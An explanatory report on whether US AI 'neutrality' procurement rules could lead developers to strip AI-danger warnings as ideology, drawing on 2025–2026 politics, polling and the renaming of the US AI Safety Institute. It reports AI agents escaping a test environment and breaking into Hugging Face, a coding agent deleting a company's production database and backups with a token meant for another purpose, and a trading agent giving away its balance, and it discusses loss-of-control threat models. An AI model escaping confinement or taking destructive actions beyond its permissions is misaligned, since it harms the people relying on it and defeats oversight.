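# Could US neutrality rules for AI treat warnings about AI danger as ideological content?

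## How a warning about AI could come to be removed as ideology

In July 2025 President Donald Trump ordered US federal agencies to buy only AI language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. The order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), names diversity, equity and inclusion as the ideology at issue and does not mention the dangers of AI. In September 2026 Trump posted that the idea of AI "taking over the World, destroying Humanity" was a hoax. According to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026), he also suggested that the people calling for guardrails had earlier warned about climate change, which he calls a hoax too.

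Together, the order and the posts raise the possibility that a developer would have to remove a model's warnings about AI. This could happen if concern about AI counts as an ideology and the models that the government buys must be free of ideology. Whether it does depends on a series of mostly routine decisions, such as how a contracting officer reads a clause and how many versions of a model a company is willing to maintain.

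### The concern, and the models that voice it

AI-risk concern is the view that advanced AI could cause very large harm, including through loss of human control. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science that over 100 experts helped produce, defines loss of control as a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. A system would need the ability to undermine human control and some tendency to do so, and people would have to deploy it where it had the opportunity. Experts disagree widely about how likely this is. Some find human extinction plausible, while others expect that AI will never gain the necessary abilities or that monitoring will detect the problem in time.

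In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues judged that existing systems lacked those abilities, based on evidence published before December 2025. In July 2026 OpenAI's AI agents (models that use tools to carry out tasks without constant supervision) escaped a confined test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share code. NDTV's *Musk, Altman Say They Agree With Anthropic CEO On Slowing Down AI* (2026) recounts the episode. The break-in was well short of a permanent loss of control, but it helped shift the debate from hypothetical systems to existing ones, as Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes* points out.

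This concern might appear in the answers of large language models (LLMs), which are trained on large amounts of text and respond to prompts in ordinary language. A developer starts with pre-training, which takes weeks or months and gives the model broad information, including what people have written about AI. After that, the developer can change the model's answers at three points.

Warnings about AI danger could be removed during post-training, the later stage in which the developer shapes the model's behaviour, for instance by rewarding some answers and penalising others. If graders mark down every answer that mentions loss of control, the model will tend to stop mentioning it. The developer could also use the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's question. One added instruction not to raise speculative risks might be enough. Warnings could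 also be blocked by an output filter, separate software that checks each answer for content its operators have chosen to exclude.

A developer can write a system prompt or turn on a filter for one customer, but post-training changes the model itself, so it affects everyone who uses that version. It can also change answers that nobody meant to change.

The warnings that models give about AI already depend partly on post-training. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 models, with no system prompt, for the probability that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent disempowerment. The median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of models fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. Kauk thinks these answers probably echo human writing, as shaped by the developers' choices in training. A neutrality rule (a government requirement that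 a model's outputs not favour a party or ideology) would give the government influence over those choices too, for its own reasons.

### The government as buyer and as regulator

Trump's order sets terms for the AI models the government buys. It does not regulate the wider market, and it states that the government "should be hesitant to regulate" how private-market models work. A developer that dislikes the terms can decline the sale. If it signs and then fails to comply, it gets a reasonable period to fix the fault, after which the agency can end the contract and charge the company for taking the model out of service.

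That is much milder than a ban, but it still puts pressure on companies. Homeland Security Newswire's *From Oversight to Coercion*, an opinion piece by a philosopher, notes that a single Defense Department AI contract can be worth billions of dollars and can lead to further government work. The philosopher argues that the order left companies free to do as they liked with their products, but made ethics protections a political liability by labeling them "woke". The same incentives could give a company a motive to remove a warning about AI, but the piece discusses protections rather than warnings and doesn't show that any company has removed one.

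The same government is also willing to regulate AI. ABC News mentions a temporary federal ban on one of the more advanced models from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. A developer whose model has been banned may worry more about a procurement clause than its wording justifies.

A developer under pressure to drop an AI warning could, however, quote the administration in its defence. In March 2026 the administration sent Congress a set of legislative recommendations, the National Policy Framework for AI, which warns against government "coercing AI providers to alter content based on ideological agendas". Smith (2026), in *The Trump Administration's AI Policy Framework Has an Ideology*, cites the line as a contradiction, since in Smith's view the framework is itself ideological. The developer could cite it literally, as an objection to the pressure. That would embarrass officials but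 not bind them, because the framework is only a proposal.

### Five steps from label to removal

An AI warning is a statement in a model's output that AI systems or their development are dangerous. For a neutrality rule to remove one from general use, five things have to happen:

1. Officials or their allies label the concern ideological.
2. Somebody with authority reads a rule against ideological content as covering it.
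3. Somebody tests the model for such content, or reports an answer that contains it.
4. The developer changes the model.
5. The change reaches users beyond the government.

If the chain stops after step four, federal staff lose the warning but the public still gets it.

The first step is political coding, in which people come to treat a claim as the mark of a party or ideology, whatever the evidence for it. Mother Jones' *The Trump administration's hard-on for AI, explained* (2026) quotes Trump's post that those who warn about AI are "the same people" who warned about the climate. In *Scoop*, Curi and Caputo (2026) quote a source close to the administration who called Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, "the embodiment of an ideology". But they also describe AI safety as a bipartisan issue, so warnings about AI are not yet firmly tied to one party, and a social media post is not an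 instruction to contracting officers.

Step two is harder, partly because the law already recognizes concern about losing control of AI. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) points to California's Senate Bill 53, which includes loss of control among the critical safety incidents that developers of advanced AI should identify and report, and to the European Union's code of practice, which classes it as a systemic risk. An official could still call the concern an ideology, but would have to justify the label.

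The third step does not require an official, because a developer that fears losing its contract may run the test itself. Steps three and four would then both happen inside the company and leave no public trace, so a lack of known removals is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. Step five depends largely on the extra work of maintaining two versions of a model instead of one.

### One question, three answers

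Suppose a federal analyst gives a model a plan to let AI agents run an agency's payments system and asks it to review the plan and its risks. Here are three answers the model might give.

Answer A lists documented incidents. Geo News' *AI agent goes rogue, deletes entire production database of company* describes one from April 2026, when a coding agent at PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental firms, deleted the company's production database and all its backups in nine seconds without asking anyone. The agent had run into a credentials problem during a routine job and used an access token created for another purpose. Ta Nea's *Αδιανόητο* (2026) adds that the three months of lost data included payment records, and that the hosting provider later restored everything from emergency backups.

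An incident from that February is even closer to the analyst's plan. An autonomous trading agent, Lobstar Wilde, responded to a joking request for money on social media by sending its entire balance of more than 52 million crypto tokens. The intended gift was about 52,000, according to SMARTmania's *Šílená chyba umělé inteligence. Robot uvěřil vtipu a během sekundy rozdal miliony*, and nobody could reverse the transfer. The system had no step for human approval, according to COINTURK's *Lobstar Wilde kripto cüzdanında yapay zekâ hatası*. Answer A might close with the Hugging Face attack, over which California is suing OpenAI. The attack allegedly involved 700 agents, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI's Agents Broke Out, and California Sent the Bill* (2026).

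All of this is factual reporting, and the analyst can check whether the events happened. Details may be wrong. For example, estimates of the Lobstar Wilde transfer's value differ widely, from about £185,000 in SMARTmania to about $441,000 in COINTURK. A wrong figure should be corrected, regardless of the politics of whoever supplied it.

Answer B includes the same incidents and adds an unrequested warning that more advanced AI might escape human control, along with the range of expert opinion on how likely that is. This forecast is contested. In the 2023 survey that Kauk uses for comparison, 1,321 AI researchers gave a median probability of 5% for extinction or similar disempowerment, but the middle 90% of their answers ran from 0% to 70%.

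*Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects several researchers' high estimates of the risk of human extinction from AI: Evan Hubinger of Anthropic puts it above 10% within a decade; Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, puts it at about 50% with no stated time limit; and Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly puts it at 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. These estimates are hard to compare because they cover different periods and assume different conditions. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) is more sceptical, finding only "weak plausibility" for loss-of-control scenarios, but it still recommends continued monitoring.

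Nobody can check a forecast like this today, but a model can report the disagreement about it accurately or inaccurately. A version of Answer B that simply put the risk at 10% would mislead the analyst and would need fixing on grounds of accuracy alone. As Kauk observes, the models convey a consensus that does not exist among humans.

Answer B is more relevant to a payments system than it first appears. Bengio and colleagues list financial systems among the critical environments that bear on loss-of-control risk, and the authority to initiate financial transactions among the permissions that do. Still, a developer might reasonably train a model to stick to the question, which would remove Answer B for reasons unrelated to ideology, so a missing warning doesn't prove that anyone removed it as partisan content.

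Answer C is a policy recommendation that AI development should be slowed. It is a respectable one, as the four biggest AI labs endorsed a slower pace on a single Saturday in September 2026, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. But incidents and probabilities alone can't establish it. It also requires a judgement about the downsides of delay and who would gain from it, so two people who agree on every fact and forecast could still disagree about slowing down. Trump holds that only China is happy about the campaign against AI. Amodei, who called for the slowdown, accepts that holding back has downsides and wants companies to take adequate time over safeguards without halting technical progress, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call*.

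Amodei's essay of 12 September contains all three kinds of statement, which is one reason people fail to distinguish them. It describes the Hugging Face attack (a fact), gives his worry that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents could be capable of taking over the entire internet (a forecast), and urges that "we must slow the pace" (a recommendation). Someone who rejects the recommendation as political can easily dismiss the incident too. Facts and forecasts can be separated from recommendations, though. Bengio and colleagues cover incidents and forecasts at great length but make no specific policy recommendations.

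The case for removal under a neutrality rule is strongest for Answer C. A model that recommends a slowdown unprompted takes a side in a live policy dispute, as does one that recommends an acceleration, and an even-handed rule would treat the two alike. Answer A is the easiest to defend, because the order also requires truthfulness and the analyst asked about risks. Removing it would also do the most direct damage, since the analyst might approve the payments plan without hearing about Lobstar Wilde. Answer B is the hard case. Trump calls its subject a hoax and the analyst did not ask about it, but an accurate account of expert disagreement is not a partisan judgement.

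The cases that test the five steps are these:

- September 2026: the political fight over "doomer", a mostly hostile label for people who think advanced AI may cause catastrophe.
- June 2025 and autumn 2026: the two renamings of the US AI Safety Institute, first to CAISI and then to CAISSI.
- July 2025: the AI Action Plan, with its list of terms to cut from federal risk guidance.
- July 2025: Executive Order 14319, the procurement order, and the budget office's later memorandum on how to apply it.
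- 2026: the federal contract clause on "unsolicited ideological content".
- From 2025: the bias evaluations that developers publish, which score a model's answers for political slant.
- 2026: the government's dispute with Anthropic.

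## The "doomer" label in US politics, and whether the concern divides by party

In February 2025, Vice President JD Vance told an international summit in Paris that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. He said that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future. He conceded that some safety concerns were legitimate, but advised suspicion when a large incumbent asks for safety regulation, because the rules may benefit the incumbent more than the public.

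When Vance said in Paris that American AI should stay free of ideological bias, he meant slanted answers and censorship, not AI safety. The administration therefore started out with two separate complaints: some models were biased, and safety advocates were holding the industry back. The July 2025 procurement order addresses the first, and the "doomer" label expresses the second. The order threatens warnings about AI danger mainly if officials start to treat the two complaints as one.

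David Sacks, a venture capitalist who became the White House's AI and cryptocurrency "czar", did a lot to link concern about AI danger to party politics. In October 2025 he accused Anthropic of using fear-mongering to pursue regulatory capture (bending regulation to a company's own advantage). He has also portrayed alarm about AI as the work of a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex" that includes former Biden officials, according to Basu (2026), in *I am the Hoax Buster*. Including the Biden officials tied the concern to a party, which accusing a company of exaggerating for profit would not have done on its own.

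For a while the label had little influence on policy. In May 2026 the White House was considering a formal government review of new models before release, partly because the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model had alarmed national security officials. The Week's *AI* quotes a remark that the administration had "pulled a 180". Trump issued an order on AI oversight in June. Sacks left the czar job in March according to The Week, or in May according to CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, but he still co-chairs the president's council of science and technology advisers.

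### From "doomer" to "hoax"

President Trump took up the theme in September 2026. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, accused Anthropic and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives by developing self-improving AI. Four days later Amodei published his essay calling for a slowdown, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceXAI backed him. Trump replied on 14 September with a series of social media posts.

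The New Republic's *Trump Tries to Push AI Conspiracy in Order to Protect His Agenda* reproduces several of Trump's posts. In one, he listed the fear of AI as a hoax, along with the Russia investigation and his two impeachments. In another, quoted in The Daily Beast's *MAGA Donors Turn on Trump Over Key Issue*, he blamed "Radical Left Dumocrats" and compared the fear to global warming. Basu describes this as moving a complex debate into the "partisan grammar" of Trump's movement, and that seems right. The posts are a very clear example of political coding because Trump says who makes the claim and which other claims it resembles, but very little about whether it is true.

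His one argument is that no industry's leaders have ever called for regulation that would bankrupt them, so something must be going on. He doesn't consider that they might mean it. Blaming Democrats for the panic is also odd, because its best-known voices that week were the heads of AI companies, including Musk, a Trump donor.

Sacks was more careful. He told CBS News that the alarm was "becoming a panic" and that political actors had an incentive to amplify it before an election, but also that caution was warranted and the risks were manageable. Mint's *Trump adviser Sacks says AI fears driven by fear-mongering playbook* reports that on 16 September he blamed advocacy campaigns and media coverage, and spoke of a "fear-mongering playbook". Hallas (2026), in *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*, reports that he also suggested somebody had "orchestrated" Coxon's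 resignation. "Political ploy" is the headline's wording.

Many people on the right disliked this. *Trump Goes After AI Doomers* (2026), a commentary on the conservative site PJ Media, calls the "manufactured hoax" line unhelpful and recommends listening to the warnings. Republican donors complained anonymously that Trump was ignoring voters' fears in an election year. The Daily Beast, citing Politico, quotes one of them as saying, "While AI may not kill us all, it might kill vulnerable Republicans this year." Another donor thought voters cared about data centres and diesel prices and hardly at all about AI safety.

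### The memo on effective altruism

A memo began circulating inside the White House in the week of 21 September. Curi and Caputo, who obtained it, attribute it to a Trump political adviser who does not work for the White House, so it is not a government document.

Its target is effective altruism, a movement associated with the philosopher Peter Singer, among others. Members try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. They have funded and worked on global health, animal welfare and, increasingly, the risks of advanced AI.

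The adviser writes that effective altruism "built the AI-doom pipeline" and names Amodei among the people who built its network. The adviser also names Amodei's sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, whose husband once led a philanthropy that funded AI safety work, and calls these connections "The Anthropic knot". According to the memo, effective altruists put foreigners before citizens, shrimp before families and possible machine minds before Americans.

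Elsewhere in the memo, the adviser lists abortion, veganism and civil rights for "digital minds", but does not directly tie any of them to Amodei. The adviser also mentions Sam Bankman-Fried, the convicted cryptocurrency fraudster who was once the movement's most famous donor, without linking him to those issues. Dario Amodei says he is not a member of the movement, and Daniela Amodei has said she does not identify with the term.

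Curi and Caputo describe an attack on the people who worry about AI. They report no argument in the memo that the forecasts are wrong, and nothing about what models may say or which ones the government should buy. Their account is strong evidence for step one, the labelling, but it doesn't show step two, in which somebody with authority reads a rule as covering the concern. The attack might still help an official who wanted to take that step, because a rule against ideology has to be applied to an identifiable ideology. "Doomer" is only an insult, whereas effective altruism is a movement with a name, a literature and donors.

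### Is the concern an ideology?

There is a decent case that it is, starting with the funding. Open Philanthropy, a funder close to effective altruism and now called Coefficient Giving, paid for much of the early work on AI risk. Its main donor, the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, has also given heavily to Democrats and invested early in Anthropic. Sacks makes a similar complaint about METR, a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous abilities. Asianet Newsable's *White House says AI fears 'overblown', puts onus on tech companies* reprints a post in which he told AI companies to stop pretending that METR was independent, given its links to Anthropic's investors and staff. If one network pays the researchers, the testers and the campaigners, they are not independent of one another, and their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

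That is a good reason not to judge the worry by how many people voice it. But it has no bearing on whether an AI agent broke into Hugging Face. The worry also spread beyond the network long ago. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction or similar disempowerment was 5%.

The forecasts themselves are more open to this criticism. Answers to that question ran from 0% to 70%, even leaving out the most extreme replies. When experts with the same evidence disagree by that much, they are probably also influenced by something else, such as temperament or a general view of technology. The same applies to optimists. When Trump told technology executives by telephone that "the robots will not be taking over", he was also making a forecast. A neutrality rule that removed pessimistic forecasts but left optimistic ones would favor one side.

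People who worry about AI also tend to want the same policies, such as outside audits, government review before release and a slower pace, which can make the worry itself look like part of a political programme. But Sacks accepts that there are risks to manage, and says that a company that can't control its technology shouldn't build it, while opposing new regulation. A contracting officer can likewise distinguish a warning about AI danger from a call for regulation.

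Another charge is that the warnings serve commercial advantage, which was Vance's point in Paris. Sacks accuses the leading laboratories of wanting antitrust law suspended so that they can form a cartel, and an approval process to replace ordinary product liability. He says they also want their favoured evaluators to police competitors who are far from the frontier. *Big Tech is leading AI safety guardrail calls* (Hallas, 2026) cites critics who expect the safety push to sideline US companies that favour open-source models, which anyone can download and run.

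This is probably the strongest of these arguments, because it doesn't require anyone to be lying. An executive can sincerely believe in a rule that happens to hurt competitors. But the argument is hard to reconcile with Trump's claim that regulation would bankrupt the same executives. ABC News reported that stocks slipped on the morning of 14 September at the prospect of a slower build-out, which one would not expect if investors thought a slowdown would help the industry. People who play down the danger also have financial interests. Jensen Huang, who calls the fears overblown, runs Nvidia, which sells the chips, and Sacks is a technology investor. If a financial stake makes a claim ideological, their reassurances are ideological too.

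Finally, the critics are not all Republicans. Curi and Caputo quote a Democratic donor who calls the beliefs of effective altruists crazy and dangerous, and is even harsher about what they say on AI safety. The donor is also a technology entrepreneur with money in an AI company, which is a reason to give the quotation less weight. It still offers some support for the claim that the concern is an ideology, since it suggests that this criticism isn't limited to Trump supporters. But it counts against the claim that the concern is partisan, because a view that a Democratic donor attacks and Musk endorses is not specific to Democrats.

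It is fair to call effective altruism an ideology, if that means a shared set of values and priorities, and "slow down AI" is a political demand, but an accurate summary of what experts expect from AI is neither an ideology nor a political demand.

### What the polls show by party

Repeated polling makes it easier to check whether the concern is partisan. The earliest result in the table below comes from an April 2025 University of Massachusetts Amherst poll, which Eichen, Theodoridis and colleagues describe in *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue* (2025). CTech reports on a survey of 2,014 Americans that the research firm Public First ran for the Financial Times. For the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), University of Pennsylvania researchers asked one question of 1,330 adults in the spring and 1,320 in the summer, with 1,241 people in both groups.

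YouGov (2026) polled at the start of June. Days after the "hoax" posts, it asked a different question, reported in its *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) covers a Politico survey of 2,064 adults, grouped by their 2024 vote rather than by party. The two October results come from an AP-NORC poll, reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), and an ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll, reported in The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*.

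| Source | When | Answer | Democrats | Republicans | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eichen and colleagues | April 2025 | AI will threaten the future of humanity | 60% | 53% | 7 |
| CTech | January 2026 | AI should be regulated | 81% | 78% | 3 |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | February–March 2026 | Government has done "too little" to regulate AI | 77% | 53% | 24 |
| YouGov | 29 May–1 June 2026 | AI is advancing too quickly | 71% | 66% | 5 |
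| Annenberg Public Policy Center | June–July 2026 | Government has done "too little" to regulate AI | 80% | 58% | 22 |
| The Blaze | 13–15 September 2026 | At least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity | 72% | 61% | 11 |
| YouGov | 18–21 September 2026 | AI risks are "very serious" | 53% | 29% | 24 |
| Los Angeles Times | Published October 2026 | AI is developing "too fast" | about 75% | about 50% | about 25 |
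| The Pulse of NH | October 2026 | "High risk" of human extinction | 40% | 24% | 16 |

Democrats are more worried than Republicans in every row of the table, but the gaps are modest by American standards. Trump likes to compare AI with climate change, which 78% of Democrats and 23% of Republicans called a major threat in a 2022 Pew survey. No gap in the table is even half that size.

The gap between the parties also depends heavily on how the question is worded. They barely differ on whether AI should be regulated at all, but differ by more than 20 points on whether the government has done too little, perhaps because Republicans are reluctant to criticise Trump. Even so, a majority of Republicans said it had done too little both times the question was asked. In the Politico poll, 17% of each side chose the most extreme answer, that AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, while 58% of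 the left and 44% of the right favoured pausing development.

About 8 in 10 adults in the AP-NORC poll, including most Democrats and most Republicans, said it was extremely or very important for the government to ensure that AI stays under human control.

Other surveys found similar results. In Politico's *Poll* (2026), published in May, Trump's 2024 voters split evenly, 42% to 42%, over whether AI's benefits outweigh its risks, and only 13% wanted the federal government to stay out of regulating it. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* reports that 8 in 10 of the 1,001 registered voters in a December 2025 survey preferred a careful approach to a rapid one, although the question gave staying ahead of countries like China as the reason for speed. Institute for Family Studies' *Trump Voters in Red States Oppose AI Accelerationism* reports that Trump voters in Republican states lean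 towards candidates who would regulate AI companies. The institute is advocating a position, so its result deserves less weight than the others.

Voters also don't clearly favor either party on AI. *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reports that Republicans had a small edge when a New York Times/Siena poll asked which party voters trust more on the issue. ScienceBlog's *Most Americans think AI will make their lives worse* covers an Annenberg survey in which 24% of people said that Kamala Harris and Trump would have done roughly the same job on AI, compared with 7% who said so about immigration.

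These opinions may be weakly held, though. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports on a survey of 3,008 registered voters in which 27% thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, but only 6% put AI among their two most important issues. People who rarely think about a subject are usually easier for a politician to persuade.

### Are politicians widening the gap?

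The table gives some grounds for thinking that Trump was persuading Republicans to adopt his view. In June, 66% of Republicans told YouGov that AI was advancing too quickly. By October, after the "hoax" posts, only about half told AP-NORC that it was developing too fast. Democrats' views hardly changed.

But different organisations ran the two polls, on different samples and with slightly different wording, and that alone could account for much of the change. The national total has also barely moved since the start of the year. In February, 63% said "too quickly" in Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), against 64% in the AP-NORC poll. Annenberg did repeat an identical question, and its gap went from 24 points to 22, which is within the margin of error. Both Annenberg rounds took place before September, so a third would resolve much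 of the uncertainty.

Some of the divergence also began before the posts and came from a change in Democrats' opinions. The Washington Times (2026), citing an annual Axios Harris poll on corporate reputations, reports that Democrats and Republicans had roughly the same opinion of AI companies in 2024, but that by 2026 Democrats had almost nothing favourable to say about them. This is hostility to the companies rather than fear of catastrophe, and it could even make a Democrat less inclined to believe Amodei.

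In *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026) surveyed 129 state legislators in 44 states and studied debates over AI laws in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois. They attribute the early bipartisanship on AI to advocates who recruited credible voices from both parties, especially academics, and who kept AI separate from subjects that already divided the parties. Trump's posts, by contrast, group AI with climate change and the Russia investigation, which gives Republicans a ready-made attitude to it.

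There is also experimental work, although none of it tests a "hoax" message from a president. In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) ran a survey experiment with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy, and concluded that politicising AI reduces its potential to mobilise people. If that also holds for catastrophic risk, the label might do more to make people tune out than to turn Republicans against the concern. *The Potential for Political Backlash Against AI*, based on a survey of 6,056 Americans and Canadians, gives more reason to expect a partisan split, because it finds that people's theories about who wins and loses from AI already line up with their politics. But those theories are about jobs and prices, and someone could easily fear for their job without fearing a rogue AI.

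The most useful evidence comes from Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026), which describes two rounds of tests on how to persuade people that AI poses catastrophic risks. The first script relied on warnings from Musk, Altman and Amodei, which liberals found fairly convincing and conservatives did not. In the second round, the researchers replaced those warnings with the story of the Hugging Face break-in, which had a sizable persuasive effect. The comparison isn't clean, because the break-in was also widely covered in the news between the rounds. Still, it suggests that conservatives were objecting more to the three executives than to the warning itself.

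A conservative reader is more likely to see a model's warning about AI as partisan if it relies on the opinion of Anthropic's chief executive than if it describes what 700 agents did to Hugging Face. A developer worried about a neutrality rule could rewrite the warning around the incident without losing anything of value, which would be much better than deleting the warning.

### Bills, an accord and "guardrails"

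Members of both parties have been legislating as if the risk might be real. The most lopsided vote came in July 2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from Trump's tax and spending bill. Eichen and colleagues recount that seventeen Republican governors had opposed the ban. A senator could have voted to protect the powers of the states, or children online, without considering loss of control, so the vote is weaker evidence of bipartisan concern about AI than is often claimed.

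That September, the Republican senator Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal proposed a bill that would have the Department of Energy test advanced AI systems for dangers that explicitly include loss of control. It has not become law. More recent proposals have less balanced support from the two parties. The SAFE AI Act, a draft that would put government evaluators inside AI companies, had one Republican backer as of early December 2026, according to Transformer, a publication on AI policy. The bill to ban superintelligence that The Blaze mentions comes from the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders. There is much less bipartisan support for these stronger measures than for testing models.

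Trump himself then provided some of the best evidence against his label. On 29 September 2026, fifteen days after the "hoax" posts, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies commit to "four layers of controls and audits" to ensure their models act as intended, including internal evaluations, audits by an outside firm and reviews by each company's board. The commitments are voluntary, but CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, which sets out the terms, quotes Trump calling them "morally binding".

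The accord's four layers of controls would be unnecessary if AI danger were a hoax. Trump did not withdraw the word "hoax", and he may see no contradiction, since a president can want companies to police their products while thinking that talk of extinction is nonsense. But the accord makes it hard to argue that the government regards the whole subject of AI danger as a partisan invention. Amodei's company, Anthropic, signed it even though the Pentagon had tried to label the company a security risk earlier in the year. On 4 October Trump also announced a task force, led by the director of national intelligence, to coordinate AI policy across the government.

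By early November he was telling reporters "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the country far behind China, according to Reuters. Many people who worry about AI could accept that policy position.

A contracting officer could quote the president to justify either treating an AI warning as ideology or leaving it alone. Neither the posts nor the accord defines what counts as ideological in a federal purchase.

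## The renaming of the US AI Safety Institute

The US government's main body for testing advanced AI models has had three names in three years. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and has been the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) since autumn 2026. The first change dropped "safety" from the name. The second replaced "AI" with "super intelligence", the term President Trump prefers. An office with "safety" in its name would be an obvious target if officials had started to treat concern about AI danger as an ideology.

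The institute dates from an executive order that President Biden issued in October 2023. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency. Under Biden, its staff studied whether models could help people launch cyberattacks or make chemical and biological weapons. They were also supposed to find out whether models might become deceptive and dangerous as models advanced, a concern close to loss of control.

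The institute depended on companies to cooperate voluntarily. Anthropic and OpenAI signed the first agreements in August 2024, giving the institute access to their major new models before and after release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. NIST also recruited a consortium of more than 280 outside organisations to help develop guidelines and measurements.

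### Republican reports of "AI censorship"

Republicans in Congress were already accusing the government of censoring AI before Trump returned to office. In December 2024 the House Judiciary Committee and its subcommittee on the "weaponization" of the federal government published the report *Censorship's Next Frontier*. In March 2025 the committee's chairman, Jim Jordan, asked 16 technology companies for their correspondence with the Biden administration about suppressing content, according to the Benton Institute's *Chairman Jordan Seeks Documents About Biden-Harris Censorship Pressure on Artificial Intelligence Companies*.

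Alliance Defending Freedom (ADF), a conservative Christian legal group, cited the House report that same month when it requested the institute's internal papers. The search terms in ADF (2025) are a good guide to what the critics suspected. They include "misinformation", "disinformation", "harmful bias" and any word beginning with "homogeniz", but nothing about catastrophe or loss of control.

Senator Ted Cruz's staff made the case at greater length in autumn 2025, after the first renaming, in the Senate Commerce Committee's *The Mechanics of Government Censorship*. Most of it concerns a cybersecurity agency's dealings with social media companies, but in a few pages the staff argue that NIST told developers to manage risks such as hateful content, harmful bias and misinformation, and that the AI Safety Institute then set up a testing programme called ARIA to look for them. The committee says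 that companies that had signed Biden's voluntary AI pledge had to take part, and concludes that the administration "had begun to establish a censorship apparatus for AI".

This argument has some merit, because a company has good reason to listen when a government that could regulate it or buy from it tells it which speech is harmful. But the committee's pages on NIST give no example of an answer that a developer changed.

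"Red-teaming" means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. The committee objects that Biden's officials stretched the term to cover discrimination and misinformation. The definition it quotes also covers "unforeseen or undesirable system behaviors", which would include an agent escaping from a test environment, but the committee does not specifically object to that part.

Congressional reports described federal AI safety work as censorship, but they were referring to the work on bias and misinformation. "Safety" was also the name for the work on dangerous models, so deleting the word to get rid of the work on bias and misinformation would also affect the work on dangerous models.

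Campaigns against AI censorship could even protect warnings about AI. A 2026 bill from Representative Harriet Hageman, which relies partly on the House report, would let Americans seek redress when federal agencies censor expression on AI platforms, according to her office's *Rep. Hageman Introduces Bill to Hold Federal Employees Accountable for AI Censorship*. An official who pressed a developer to delete a warning about AI would seem to be doing what the bill is meant to stop.

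### The March 2025 research agreement

In March 2025 NIST sent the institute's partners a revised research agreement. The new version removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills expected of members, and added a request to prioritise "reducing ideological bias, to enable human flourishing and economic competitiveness". WIRED broke the story, which EMEA Tribune reposted as *Under Trump, AI Scientists Are Told to Remove ‘Ideological Bias’*. NIST also dropped work on labelling synthetic content and tracing its origin, and asked one group for testing tools that would "expand America's global AI position".

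A researcher who had worked with the institute asked WIRED what it even means for humans to flourish. The reference to flourishing probably came from the 2024 Republican platform, which promised AI development "rooted in free speech and human flourishing". In the same passage, quoted by The National, the platform accused Biden's AI order of imposing "radical left-wing ideas", so the order that led to the institute was already being described as left-wing before Trump took office.

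The agreement comes closer than anything else in this case to treating AI safety as an ideology, because NIST deleted "safety" and added "ideological bias" in the same revision. But NIST did not describe safety research as biased in the agreement, or ask anyone to count a model's warnings about AI as bias. It also deleted "fairness" and "responsible AI", which suggests that it was removing the previous administration's vocabulary in general.

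WIRED could not establish whether the new wording would affect most researchers' work, or whether the White House had helped set the new agenda. Stella Biderman, who runs Eleuther, a nonprofit that worked with the institute, thought the changes came more or less straight from the White House. She was not surprised that the plan had to be rewritten for the work to continue.

That fear was reasonable at the time. In February, the administration was planning cuts at NIST. In Axios' *How AI safety is dying in government* (2025), a former senior Commerce official warned about the consequences of being "allergic" to the word safety. The official expected little short-term harm, but worried that the government would see less of what the most powerful models could do.

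### Lutnick and "demonstrable risks"

The institute survived, and on 3 June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that it would become CAISI. He had warmly praised NIST's work on AI at his confirmation hearing, according to Fortune (2025). In the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), however, he complained that "censorship and regulations" had been used "under the guise of national security", and promised that innovators would no longer be limited by "these standards".

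Lutnick's word "censorship" echoes the congressional reports. His complaint about "regulations" is odd because the office runs on voluntary agreements. He also gave the new centre a national security mission, so he cannot have objected to security testing itself. He did not say what censorship he meant, and he never called AI safety an ideology.

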